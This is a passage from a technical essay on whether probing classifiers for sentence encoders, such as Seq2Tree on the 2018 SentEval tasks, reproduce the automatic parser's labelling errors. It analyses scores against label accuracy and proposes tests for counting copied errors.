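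The probe's score exceeds the share of correct labels on all four tasks even after allowing for sampling error, but the evidence is much stronger for SubjNum and ObjNum than for the other two. A probe that copied none of the parser's errors could score 95.1% on ObjNum only if 95.1% of the labels were correct. In that case, a sample of 200 should contain about 10 wrong labels, but the author who checked the sample found 27. For SubjNum, the author found 24 where about 10 were expected. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

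For TopConst, about 21 wrong labels would be enough to explain the score without any copying, and the author found 32. A sample with 32 or more wrong labels would turn up about 1% of the time. For Tense, the figures are 18 and 30, and the probability is about 0.5%. These probabilities are small, but an unlucky sample could have occurred on any of several tasks.

The other two architectures show a similar pattern. With BiLSTM-last, Seq2Tree scored 94.4% on SubjNum and 94.7% on ObjNum, and with Gated ConvNet it scored 94.5% and 94.3%. All four scores are far above the upper ends in the table. On TopConst, however, Gated ConvNet's 88.9% is just below the upper end of 89.1%, and on Tense, BiLSTM-last's 89.9% is almost exactly at the upper end. Every comparison uses the same 200 checked sentences per task, so the results do not confirm one another independently. If the Tense sample happened to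 contain too many errors, it made every encoder's Tense score look suspicious.

Anchoring in the hand check could matter more than sampling error, because if the published label accuracies are too high, the probes copied even more errors. If label accuracy on ObjNum were 80%, for example, the minimum copying rate would be about 76%.

The published bound could also be too low. Conneau and colleagues define it as the share of sentences "correctly annotated by the automated procedure", which might be stricter than the share with a correct label. Suppose the parser picks the wrong noun as the direct object, but both that noun and the real object are singular. The label NN is still correct, but the author may have counted the sentence as an error. About 17 of the 27 errors would have to be of this kind to explain the whole ObjNum excess, which seems a lot, though nothing published rules it out.

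### High scores without a parser

Training on parser output cannot be the only reason encoders score above the label accuracy of 85.0% on Tense, because 16 of the 21 encoders without such training also do. They include the untrained BiLSTM-max at 89.2% and SkipThought at 90.3%. Averaging the word vectors, with no encoder, gives 89.1%. Seq2Tree, which was trained on parser output, scores 90.9%, only 0.4 points above the score for translation into German.

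Later studies also found probe scores above label accuracy with other encoders. In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018) ran the suite on eleven ways of making sentence vectors, and ten of them scored above 85.0% on Tense. The best was an average of vectors from ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. One version scored 90.3% on Tense and 85.0% on TopConst, and another scored 91.2% on SubjNum and 89.1% on ObjNum, all above label accuracy.

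Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, report similar figures for the language model BERT. They averaged the vectors in each of its twelve layers and trained a probe on each average. The probes' scores for tense rose from 87% in the first layer to 89% in the fourth and stayed there through the last.

Most of these Tense scores, including those of averaged word vectors, the untrained BiLSTM-max and BERT, are below 89.9%, the upper end of the range that sampling error allows. SkipThought and the German translation encoder exceed it by less than a point. Small differences in set-up can change a score by as much as that. When Perone and colleagues averaged fastText vectors, they got 87.4% on Tense, nearly two points less than Conneau and colleagues had.

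Redundancy may explain why Tense stands out. A probe that always picked the most common tense in the sentence would score 95.2%, about ten points above label accuracy, so it would match at least 68% of the wrong labels.

This calculation probably makes the shortcut look more suspicious than it is. Conneau and colleagues presumably counted tenses using the parser's own tags. When a sentence has only one verb and the parser tags it wrongly, the label and the most common tense are wrong together. A probe on averaged word vectors has no access to those tags, so it would have to make the same mistake from the words alone. For subjects and objects, the shortcut matches the labels less often than the labels are correct, so it can't by itself raise a probe's score above label accuracy. Averaged word vectors do score below label accuracy on both tasks.

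The strict-checking problem is also most serious for Tense. If the parser takes the wrong verb as the main one, the tense label is usually still right, because the verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. If the author counted such sentences as errors, the true label accuracy on Tense could be close to 90%. That would explain why encoders as different as BERT, SkipThought and an untrained network all score within a point or two of each other, with very few copied errors. The Tense scores alone are therefore weak evidence that any encoder, including Seq2Tree, copies parser errors.

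Translation encoders provide a better test, because they also exceed label accuracy on the two number tasks. With BiLSTM-max, the excess is 2.3 to 2.9 points on SubjNum and 1.5 to 3.0 points on ObjNum, which is within the sampling error for each task. Averaging over Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum reduces that error. The average label accuracy is 86.5%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the translation encoders' average scores are 2.9 to 3.8 points above it. So their probes probably reproduced some label errors on at least one of the three tasks. But much of this excess comes from Tense. Without Tense, the average excess is at most about 3 points, which is within the 3.3-point margin of error.

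Seq2Tree is in a different position. On the two number tasks together, its average score is almost 8 points above label accuracy.

### Better grammar or more copied errors

Seq2Tree's lead on ObjNum is good evidence that it differs from the translation encoders, but the lead doesn't show how. Its vectors might contain either more of the parser's errors or more correct information about grammar. In both cases, the probe learns the parser's errors from its training labels.

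The scores fit both explanations. If the probes for Seq2Tree and for translation into German each get 95% of the correctly labelled ObjNum sentences right, their scores of 95.1% and 89.5% imply that Seq2Tree's probe copied 96% of the wrong labels and the other probe 54%. If both probes instead copied 80% of the wrong labels, the same scores imply that Seq2Tree's probe got 97% of the correctly labelled sentences right and the other probe 91%. In the second case, training on parser output made the encoder better at grammar without changing the copying rate.

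Conneau and colleagues support their explanation by comparing tasks. Seq2Tree does about as well as the translation encoders on SOMO (replaced words) and CoordInv (swapped clauses), whose labels don't come from a parse. A generally better encoder should have led on these tasks too. An encoder that had learned the parser's tendencies should lead only on tasks with parser-generated labels.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because neither task is a good test of grammatical information. These are the scores for BiLSTM-max, with BShift added:

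| Encoder | SOMO | CoordInv | BShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Translation (three languages) | 73.2% to 73.4% | 75.4% to 76.2% | 71.7% to 73.7% |
| Seq2Tree | 73.2% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

On SOMO, the untrained encoder scores as high as the trained ones, so the task barely distinguishes between them. CoordInv often requires understanding the order of events, and swapping two clauses usually leaves the sentence grammatical, so learning to parse should not help much. Seq2Tree scores about four points below the translation encoders on this task.

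BShift is the more relevant comparison. Swapping two neighbouring words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, and a probe can't gain anything on this task by copying a parser's mistakes. Seq2Tree still leads the best translation encoder by more than 8 points with BiLSTM-max, about 11 with Gated ConvNet and about 16 with BiLSTM-last. Training on parser output evidently made the encoder better at detecting disrupted word order, and some of its lead on the parser-labelled tasks may also reflect a real advantage.

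Seq2Tree also copied the parser imperfectly, with the BiLSTM-max version reaching only 53.7% accuracy against the parser's trees on held-out sentences from the European Parliament. But a probe for ObjNum needs only a small part of the tree, so the encoder could still have reproduced the parser's mistakes about objects and their number.

Conneau and colleagues were therefore right that Seq2Tree's scores contain an artifact, at least on SubjNum and ObjNum. Their explanation of its source is plausible, since the encoder had trained on that parser's trees, but the scores don't prove it. Probes on other encoders probably copied errors too.

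### What a simpler probe copies

The scores so far come from the multi-layer perceptron. Conneau and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which is less able to learn complicated patterns. If the encoder itself stored the parser's wrong answers in a simple form, even logistic regression should be able to predict them.

With logistic regression, Seq2Tree's BiLSTM-max scores fall to 88.7% on TopConst, 89.5% on Tense, 91.8% on SubjNum and 90.7% on ObjNum. Every score is still above label accuracy, and the minimum copying rate is about 30% on all four tasks, but no score now exceeds the upper end of the interval for its task. The four scores are stronger evidence together, because their average is 4.3 points above the average label accuracy and the margin of error on that average is about 2.4 points. So a linear probe apparently copies errors too, though we can no longer say with confidence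 on which task.

Apart from TreeDepth, the drop is largest on the number tasks, at 3.3 points for SubjNum and 4.4 for ObjNum, compared with 1.4 for Tense and 0.9 for TopConst. (TreeDepth falls by more than 9 points, but its scores are below label accuracy with either probe.) The minimum copying rate on ObjNum falls from 64% to 31%. The neural network may have gained its extra points by learning more of the parser's errors, or by extracting correct information that the encoder stored in a form logistic regression can't use.

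The wrong labels that Mohebbi and colleagues found in SubjNum show what such a learnable error can look like. The parser often labels a subject as plural when it is a name ending in *s*. In the test set, sentences about Zeus, Jess, Lois, Tomas and Justus all have the plural label NNS, although each subject is one person. Because the training and test sets have different subjects, a probe can't memorise the label for "Zeus" and would have to learn a rule such as "a name that ends in *s* is plural". It could learn such a rule if the word vectors contain some information about spelling, as fastText vectors can, because fastText can build them from parts of words.

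A neural probe seems particularly likely to adopt that rule. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained ten neural probes and ten linear ones to predict part-of-speech tags and compared their mistakes. The neural probes often tagged singular names ending in *s* as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." and the company name "Dataproducts", while the linear probes did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a neural probe is expressive enough to detect separately that a word is a name and that it looks plural, and then to combine the two. Their benchmark counted these answers as mistakes, but SubjNum would count the same mistake with "Zeus" as correct, because the parser had made it too.

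Mohebbi and colleagues left SubjNum out of their analysis because of these labels but kept Tense and ObjNum, even though the 2018 hand check found slightly more wrong labels in each of those two than in SubjNum. Readers of the data can easily see that Zeus is not plural, but they need some grammatical analysis to see that the parser has chosen the wrong object. Mohebbi and colleagues also suggest that the wrong labels explain the "low human performance" on SubjNum, but the 88.0% they refer to is the label accuracy itself.

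### Scores below label accuracy

Seq2Tree's score on TreeDepth is 63.8%, more than 20 points below the label accuracy of 84.0%, but the probe may still have copied label errors. It could have copied none of them and got 76% of the correctly labelled sentences right, copied all of them and got 57% right, or done anything in between. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47.8% to 79.8%.

The same encoder's probes copied errors on SubjNum and ObjNum, so they very likely copied some on TreeDepth too. Seq2Tree also leads the best translation encoder by 11.5 points on this task, its widest margin across the five tasks. But TreeDepth has eight classes, so a probe can predict a depth that is neither the correct one nor the parser's wrong one, and the score doesn't show how often that happened.

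Probes with very different true accuracies can score just below label accuracy. *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022) trained the same kind of language model on different tasks and probed each layer for ObjNum. Among the larger models with the longest training, the highest score was 86.4%, for a training task called First Char. The usual task, predicting hidden words, reached at most 83.8%. If 86.5% of the labels are correct, an almost perfect probe that never copied an error would score 86.4%, but so would a probe that copied every error and had a true accuracy of 72.9%.

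The comparison is also hard to use when an encoder depends on a different parser from the one that labelled the benchmark. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's encoder depends on a parser even more directly than Seq2Tree did, since it needs a parse from benepar for every new sentence. One of its six training tasks is to predict the grammatical category of each node in the tree. The probe can gain a point for a wrong answer where benepar makes the same mistake as the Stanford parser, and lose a point for a correct answer where only the Stanford parser was wrong. Both can happen in the same test set, so a score can include points for wrong answers even if it stays below the share of correct labels.

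## Tests for cases the comparison cannot settle

Comparing a probe's score with label accuracy reveals copied errors only when the score is higher, and even then it doesn't show where the errors came from. Four further tests can help, ranging in effort from a few days of hand-labelling to training new encoders. No published study seems to have used any of them to count copied errors on a parser-labelled probing benchmark. The worked examples below are therefore invented, and the real results come from related work.

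### Separate scores for correct and wrong labels

The most direct way to find a copying rate is to count copied errors. Two trained people label a random sample of test sentences without seeing the parser's labels, to avoid the anchoring that Berzak and colleagues measured. The researcher then splits the sentences by whether the parser labeled them correctly and scores the probe on each group.

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 Tense sentences, and 850 of the parser's labels are correct. Two probes each match 850 labels, so both score 85%. That equals label accuracy, and the comparison gives no sign of copying for either probe. The separate counts are very different:

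| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels matched | 760 of 850 (89%) | 820 of 850 (96%) |
| Wrong labels matched | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Score | 85% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 82% | 94% |

Probe B is 12 points better at identifying tense, but the benchmark ranks the two equally.

Some of these matches are coincidences. Tense has only two classes, so if the parser and the probe are both wrong about a sentence, they must give the same answer. Probe B is wrong on 30 of the 850 correctly labelled sentences, or 3.5%. If its mistakes were unrelated to the parser's, it would also be wrong on about 3.5% of the 150 mislabelled sentences and so match about 5 wrong labels, but it matched 30. For Probe A, coincidence would account for about 16 of the 90 matches. In a two-class task, then, independent errors should give a copying rate of 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probe's agreement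 with the correct labels, and only copying above that rate needs an explanation.

The probe may match the parser's errors because some sentences are hard for any system. A fairer baseline would be the probe's error rate on correctly labelled sentences of similar length and construction. In TreeDepth, two wrong answers can differ, so the probe and the parser should make the same error by coincidence less often. They will still do so more often than if they guessed randomly among the wrong depths, because both probably tend to miss by one or two levels.

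The precision of the result depends on the number of wrong labels in the sample. With 150 wrong labels, a copying rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes 96 wrong labels, or about 640 sentences if 85% of the labels are correct. Checking only the sentences on which the probe and the label disagree would take less work, but it would miss every copied error, because the probe and the label agree on those sentences.

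Conneau and colleagues could have run this test on the 145 wrong labels they found when they checked samples from the five tasks by hand. If they had compared those labels with Seq2Tree's answers, they could have estimated its average copying rate to within about 8 points, but they published only the share of labels that were correct.

### An audit of social workers' notes

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) report an audit that comes close to this test in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*. They generated 3,137 artificial notes about 87 fictional clients of a social services agency. To find out whether the notes were useful as training data, they trained a classifier on them to predict a client's most urgent need, such as housing or transportation, and tested it on 6,254 real notes. A language model had extracted a list of issues from each real note, and the first issue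 on the list became the note's label.

One author then labelled 250 of the real test notes by hand, seeing only the text. The author's label matched the language model's on 68.8% of them. Agreement was 94% for transportation and 85% for housing, but the author agreed with the model on only 2 of 10 notes it had labelled "other". Many of the disagreements were over notes that mention several needs, and a second person might have agreed with the model on some of them. The author gave the same label both times to all 25 notes that appeared twice in the set.

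Lin and colleagues scored three classifiers against both sets of labels. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each category so that rare needs count as much as common ones.

| Training data | Language model's labels, 6,254 notes | Author's labels, 250 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.528 | 0.598 |
| Artificial notes from the full method | 0.438 | 0.502 |
| Artificial notes from one-line prompts | 0.267 | 0.388 |

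All three scores rose and their order stayed the same. The lowest rose most, from 51% to 65% of the score of the classifier trained on real notes. Copying could produce this pattern. The classifier trained on real notes learned from the language model's labels, and the full method drew its labels from statistics of that model's output, while the one-line prompts used neither. The first two classifiers could therefore have gained points by copying the model's habits, then lost those points when a person supplied the labels.

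This is weak evidence, though, because the two columns cover different sets of notes. With 18 categories and only 250 notes, a few rare cases can shift macro-F1 considerably. It would be more informative to count how often each classifier repeated the language model's label on the 78 disputed notes, but Lin and colleagues don't give that count.

The classifiers were logistic regressions on frozen sentence vectors, so they were built just like probes. But Lin and colleagues used them to compare training data and kept the encoder fixed, so the stable order is not direct evidence of whether a ranking of encoders would also hold after the same audit.

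### Crossing the training and test labels

A copying rate doesn't show whether the encoder or the probe is responsible for the copying. To find out, a researcher can train two probes on the same encoder and sentences, one with parser labels and one with gold labels, and then test each against both kinds of label.

In another example, 150 of 1,000 test sentences have wrong parser labels. The table shows one possible result for the probe trained on parser labels and two for the probe trained on gold labels. To keep the example simple, the probe matches 810 of the 850 correct labels in all three results.

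| Training labels | Score on parser labels | Score on gold labels | Wrong labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 91.5% | 85.5% | 105 of 150 |
| Gold, first possible result | 90.0% | 87.0% | 90 of 150 |
| Gold, second possible result | 82.5% | 94.5% | 15 of 150 |

When training the probe on correct labels barely reduces the copying, the probe must be getting the parser's errors from the encoder's vectors, because it never saw them in training. Either the encoder learned the errors from the parser's trees, or the same feature of the sentence caused both systems to make the same error. When the copying almost disappears, this suggests that the probe had learned the errors from its original training labels.

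The second result shows that the correct analysis is available in the encoder's vectors, which is usually what a probing study is meant to find out. It doesn't prove that the encoder is free of the parser's errors. The vectors might contain both the parser's analysis and enough information to work out the correct one. A probe would then learn to extract the parser's analysis if trained on parser labels and the correct one if trained on gold labels.

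Existing studies each cover part of this design. The 2018 suite uses parser labels for both training and testing. Shi and colleagues trained decoders to write parse trees, mostly using a parser's output, and tested them on hand-made trees. Some recent work avoids parser labels. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which compares syntax probes with language models' performance on grammar tests, trains and tests its probes on the Penn Treebank. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates probes on the English Web Treebank and on sentences the researchers constructed. Parser errors can't inflate the scores in these two papers, but those scores also can't show how much parser errors inflate scores in other studies. None of these studies trains a probe on gold labels and tests it on parser labels, which is the combination that would reveal parser errors in the encoder.

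A treebank makes the test practical because its sentences already have hand-made trees, and running the benchmark's parser on them supplies the second set of labels. The parser must not have been trained on those sentences, or it will make unusually few mistakes. The two probes also need training sets of the same size, which the supply of gold labels may limit to thousands of sentences instead of 100,000. That is enough for a simple probe on an easy property (Shi and colleagues trained theirs on 9,000 sentences), but perhaps not for a neural probe on TreeDepth.

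*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) is the closest probing study that compares automatic and manual annotations. It examines models that turn structured facts into sentences and sometimes omit or distort one of the things they should mention. The researchers probed the encoder for signs of these mistakes and tested whether automatic annotations led to the same results as manual ones. The probes' predictions on the two datasets had correlations of 0.74 to 0.84. This suggests that the overall results are similar, but a correlation over all items can be high even if the probes reproduce most of the annotation errors, because only a minority of items contain them. The automatic labels in that study also didn't come from a parser.

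### Relabelling with a second parser

A second parser can help show whether a probe has learned one parser's peculiarities or errors that many parsers would make. Probe A matched 90 of the original parser's 150 wrong labels. A researcher runs a differently built parser on the same sentences, and it repeats 90 of the 150 errors and labels the other 60 correctly.

If Probe A matched 54 of the 90 shared errors and 36 of the 60 that only the original parser made, its copying rate is 60% in both groups. It is wrong on only about 11% of correctly labelled sentences, so independent mistakes would explain only 6 or 7 of the 36. In that case, the probe or its encoder has probably learned from the original parser. If it instead matched 84 of the shared errors and 6 of the others, almost all the errors it copied are on sentences that both parsers got wrong, and the probe may well have got them wrong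 for the same reason.

The second interpretation is less certain, because parsers with different designs can share errors for other reasons. For example, all thirteen parsers that Kummerfeld and colleagues compared were built for the Penn Treebank, and a probe trained on the output of one such parser could learn an error from it that the others also make. So a probe that copies only shared errors may still have learned them from the parser, whereas heavy copying of one parser's own errors is hard to explain unless the probe learned from that parser.

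For a two-class task, a variant of this test needs no hand-labelling. The researcher trains one probe on each parser's labels and looks at the test sentences on which the parsers disagree. Exactly one parser is right about each of these sentences. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each probe agrees with its own parser on 800. Then both probes must agree with their own parsers on at least 600 sentences, and on each of those, one probe is repeating its parser's error. The test can't show how these errors divide between the probes, and it misses errors that both parsers make.

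*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) uses relabelling, though it tests a classifier called Laya and its labels come from a language model. The training and test labels come from the same source and therefore have the same kinds of error, so the researchers had an independent labeller relabel the test items. On a mixed set of 224 items, the labeller agreed with 97.3% of the original labels. Laya scored 90.2% against the original labels and 89.6% against the new ones.

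Across all the test sets, the two labellings differed on 37 items. Laya's answer differed from the original label on 39.9% of these, compared with 12.2% of the rest. It matched the original label on about 60% of the disputed items, but without a third opinion we can't tell which of those answers were copied errors and which were correct. The disputed items were too few to affect the overall score much, and the study attributes 11% of Laya's apparent mistakes to them. Comparing the two labellings can't detect errors they share, and the same is true of comparing two parsers.

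### Comparing differently trained encoders

An untrained encoder can't have learned a parser's mistakes from the parser's trees, so any errors its probe copies must have another source. If probes on an untrained encoder and on Seq2Tree copied the same set of wrong labels at the same rate, there would be no reason to attribute the copying to Seq2Tree's training.

The 2018 study included untrained encoders, but comparing total scores isn't enough. Seq2Tree's ObjNum scores are within a point of one another across all three architectures, while the untrained scores range from 70.9% with Gated ConvNet to 81.9% with BiLSTM-max. Seq2Tree's lead over its untrained counterpart therefore ranges from 13 to 23 points, mostly because the untrained scores vary with architecture. The lead also includes any parser errors the encoder learned in training, along with any correct grammar.

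A better comparison is with an encoder trained on another parser's trees. The two encoders should have the same architecture and train on the same sentences, so that they have an equal opportunity to learn English grammar and differ mainly in which parser's errors they were trained on. The researcher then labels the benchmark with each parser and trains and tests a probe for every combination of encoder and labels.

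Suppose the encoder trained on Stanford trees scores 95% on Stanford labels and 90% on the other parser's labels, and the second encoder scores 90% and 95%. Each encoder scores 5 points higher than the other on its own parser's labels. A general advantage in grammar can't explain this pattern, because it would have helped an encoder on both sets. If the first encoder scored 95% and 94% and the second 90% and 89%, the first would be better on both sets.

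This test would settle the main question that the published Seq2Tree scores leave open, which is whether Seq2Tree's lead comes from encoding grammar better or from copying more parser errors. It also takes the most work of the tests, because matching Seq2Tree's training would mean parsing about 2 million sentences with the second parser and training another encoder on the result.

### How a test set can hide the value of training

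Comparisons with untrained encoders can mislead when a test set has easy shortcuts, because the shortcuts can make the untrained encoder look too good. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found this in edge probing, where a classifier receives the vectors for one or two words or phrases and predicts a label, such as a part of speech or the grammatical relation between them. Earlier researchers had often found little difference between trained and untrained encoders on these tests. Many concluded that the probe was learning the task by itself, and some proposed more complex probes to correct for this.

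Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data. If "Google" always has the label "organisation" in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test by memorising the word, without any information about the rest of the sentence. By their measure, this kind of memorisation could solve 89.7% of the part-of-speech test items in the English Web Treebank, but only 3.4% of the test items in a dataset of relations between nouns.

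They then removed the items that memorisation could solve and retested the language models BERT and RoBERTa, along with copies that had random weights. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, a neural probe on BERT scored 84.3% on the remaining items, compared with 48.8% for the random copy. Their reported percentage drops imply scores of about 97% and 83% on the full test set, so the gap grew from about 14 points to 35. The random copies lost more accuracy than the trained models on 11 of the 17 datasets. The main exceptions were datasets with little repetition and the task of predicting whether two words have a direct grammatical link.

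Learnable parser errors might have a similar effect. If probes on trained and untrained encoders can both learn the same wrong labels, both scores will include points for them, and the untrained encoder will seem closer to the trained one than it should. A researcher can similarly correct for this by comparing the encoders only on correctly labelled items. But the bias in this study was repetition, and people annotated most of its grammatical datasets, so its findings apply to parser labels only by analogy.

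The size of the effect may not carry over either. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the entire model, including its word vectors. With the easy items gone, the remaining items contained unfamiliar or ambiguous words, and their random encoders had no information about any of them. The untrained encoders in the 2018 suite keep their trained fastText vectors, which contain much information about tense and number. Anyone using an untrained encoder as a baseline should therefore state which parts are random.

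### Why control tasks miss copied errors

The control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is the best-known check on what a probe learns by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "hobbits" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

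A neural probe using vectors from the first layer of the language model ELMo scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy fell by just 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

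Control tasks can also improve comparisons with untrained encoders. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the ELMo layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. The untrained network's probe could rely more on recognising individual words, while ELMo's must have used something else to reach similar accuracy. Training may therefore have added more than the small accuracy gap suggests. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) also uses control tasks.

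A control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but parser errors aren't arbitrary. For example, a probe can copy the invented error with "put", "cut" and "hit" by learning one short rule, which takes hardly any memory and also works for verbs the probe has never seen. A probe can therefore do badly on a control task and still copy many of the parser's errors. Hewitt and Liang had no reason to consider this problem, since their real tags came from the hand-annotated Penn Treebank.

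On a parser-labelled benchmark, the less accurate of two probes can have the higher selectivity. Suppose 85% of the labels are correct and both probes score 60% on a control task. The first probe always gives the correct answer, so it scores 85% on the benchmark and its selectivity is 25 points. The second matches every label, including the wrong ones, so it scores 100% and its selectivity is 40 points. Copying the parser's errors here raises the benchmark score without changing the control score.

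A control task of this design wouldn't measure memorisation for Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum. The training and test sets for these tasks share no target words, so if the random label depended on the target word, every probe would score about 50% on the test set, whatever its capacity.

A more useful control would train a probe to predict whether the parser's label is wrong, using a treebank that has both the parser's labels and the correct ones. In a two-class task, a probe raises its score by copying the parser's errors only if it can identify a group of sentences in which more than half of the labels are wrong. Suppose the control probe can find sentences with a 30% chance of a wrong label, but none above 50%. The benchmark's probe would then still score best by giving the correct answer every time, even though the parser's errors are partly predictable.

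## How copied errors distort conclusions about encoders

Researchers use probe scores to argue that an encoder captures a property, that it does so better than another encoder, that a certain layer or stage of training holds the property, or that the property helps in applications. Copied errors weaken the first claim least, because it requires only a rough estimate of the probe's true accuracy.

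### Whether an encoder captures a property

About 16% of the TopConst labels are wrong, but even if Seq2Tree's best probe copied every error, its true accuracy would be 73.6%. The baseline that uses only individual words scored 41.9%, and its true accuracy would be only 57.9% even if it were right on every mislabelled sentence. So unless the hand check was very inaccurate, Seq2Tree's vectors contain information about the top of the tree that a list of the words doesn't provide.

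Copied errors make it hard to say how much syntactic information Seq2Tree's vectors contain, but the vectors do contain some. Most of the parser's labels are correct, so a vector from which a probe can read the parser's output holds syntactic information. On the two number tasks, Seq2Tree's true accuracy is at least 83.1% and 81.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

More specific claims are less secure, such as the claim that an encoder identifies the main verb's tense and not just the most common tense in the sentence. Averaged word vectors, which discard word order, scored 89.1% on Tense, and the best translation encoder scored 90.5%. A small difference in how many parser errors the two probes copied could account for those 1.4 points.

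### Which encoder captures it better

Rankings are more fragile. Suppose that 85% of the labels in a two-class task are correct, and that two encoders give these results:

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct labels (*r*) | 92% | 90% |
| Copying rate (*m*) | 30% | 80% |
| Score (*s*) | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| True accuracy (*t*) | 88.7% | 79.5% |

Measured against the correct labels, Encoder A scores 9.2 points higher than Encoder B, but B scores 5.8 points higher on the benchmark. B is slightly worse than A on the correctly labelled sentences and much worse on the mislabelled ones, where its mistakes count as correct because they match the parser's errors.

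For any two encoders tested on the same two-class task, the difference in true accuracy is

*t*_B − *t*_A = (*s*_B − *s*_A) − 2(1 − *a*)(*m*_B − *m*_A)

The correction has a factor of 2 because each copied error adds an undeserved point to the probe's score and replaces a correct answer that would have scored zero. In the example, the correction is 2 × 0.15 × 0.50, or 15 points, which turns a lead of 5.8 points into a deficit of 9.2.

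If the copying rates are equal, the correction is zero, and the benchmark shows the correct order and gap size. The order is also correct if the parser's errors are random and each probe is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled sentences. The gap between the scores is then 2*a* − 1 times the real gap, where *a* is the share of correct labels, so with 85% correct labels a real lead of 10 points appears as 7 points.

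When probes copy parser errors at different rates, the ranking of their encoders still holds as long as the lead is larger than the correction. With 85% correct labels, a lead of more than 6 points is enough if the copying rates differ by no more than 20 points. For tasks with more classes, such as TreeDepth, the formula is only approximate, because a probe can avoid the parser's error and still give a wrong answer.

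Nobody has measured how much copying rates differ between encoders on the 2018 suite. But a vector that makes the parser's output easier to predict probably makes the parser's mistakes easier to predict too, so the encoders with the highest scores may well have the highest copying rates.

Seq2Tree leads the German translation encoder by 5.6 points on ObjNum. But if Seq2Tree's copying rate is more than 21 points higher than the translation encoder's, the translation encoder is better at identifying the number of the object. On SubjNum, where Seq2Tree leads by 4.2 points, a difference of about 18 points would be enough to reverse the ranking.

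Copied errors are much less likely to explain another ranking from the same study. Conneau and colleagues concluded that training on translation makes encoders "more linguistically aware" than training on natural language inference (NLI). With BiLSTM-max, the German translation encoder leads the NLI encoder by 10.2 points on SubjNum and 9.2 on ObjNum. Its copying rate would have to be about 43 points higher than the NLI encoder's to account for the SubjNum lead, and about 34 points higher to account for the ObjNum lead. It also leads by 7.0 points on BShift, 11.3 on SOMO and 9.4 on CoordInv, whose labels don't come from a parse.

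Comparisons between languages, like those in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, have a further problem because label accuracy may also differ between languages. The 2018 hand check covered only the English labels. Suppose a probe matches 95% of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones in every language. It will score 90.5% in a language where 90% of the labels are correct and 86.0% in one where 80% are, even though the encoder works equally well for both by these measures.

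### A recent encoder built on parse trees

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's encoder is a current example of one whose ranking depends on parser labels. It starts from GloVe, RoBERTa or Llama word vectors, and they mainly compare it with a plain average of the same vectors. The table shows the gain over that average in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

| Task | Label comes from a parse | GloVe | RoBERTa | Llama |
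|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | No | +36.2 | +12.7 | +16.2 |
| CoordInv | No | +14.3 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| TreeDepth | Yes | +13.1 | +5.9 | +9.5 |
| TopConst | Yes | +22.0 | +12.2 | +5.2 |
| Tense | Yes | +3.8 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| SubjNum | Yes | +12.1 | +5.2 | +2.5 |
| ObjNum | Yes | +13.3 | +4.5 | +3.7 |

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher average the seven tasks and conclude that their vectors encode "more linguistic information" than the alternatives. This is convincing for GloVe, because its large gain on CoordInv can't come from copying a parser. For RoBERTa and Llama, almost all the evidence apart from sentence length comes from the parser-labelled tasks. Copied errors would account for the RoBERTa version's whole lead on SubjNum if it copied wrong labels at a rate about 22 points higher than the plain average does. For the Llama version, a difference of about 10 points would be enough.

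Such a difference is plausible because benepar, which supplies the encoder's trees, may make some of the same mistakes as the Stanford parser. When the two parsers agree, the tree practically contains the answer for TopConst.

The encoder's best scores are above label accuracy on four tasks: 87.6% on TopConst, 88.4% on Tense, 91.6% on SubjNum and 88.7% on ObjNum. Each excess is small enough to be sampling error in the hand check, so these scores don't prove copying. But the paper doesn't mention the human bound or the 2018 warning about Seq2Tree, so a reader could easily take the scores as good results without considering copying.

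The comparison's published average leaves out two tasks, BShift and SOMO. Copying a parser can't help on either, so they could have shown whether the gains extend beyond parser labels. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher tried them separately and report that the encoder did not do well, presumably because the altered sentences parse badly. They plan to study how much the encoder depends on the parser's performance.

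### Which layer holds the property

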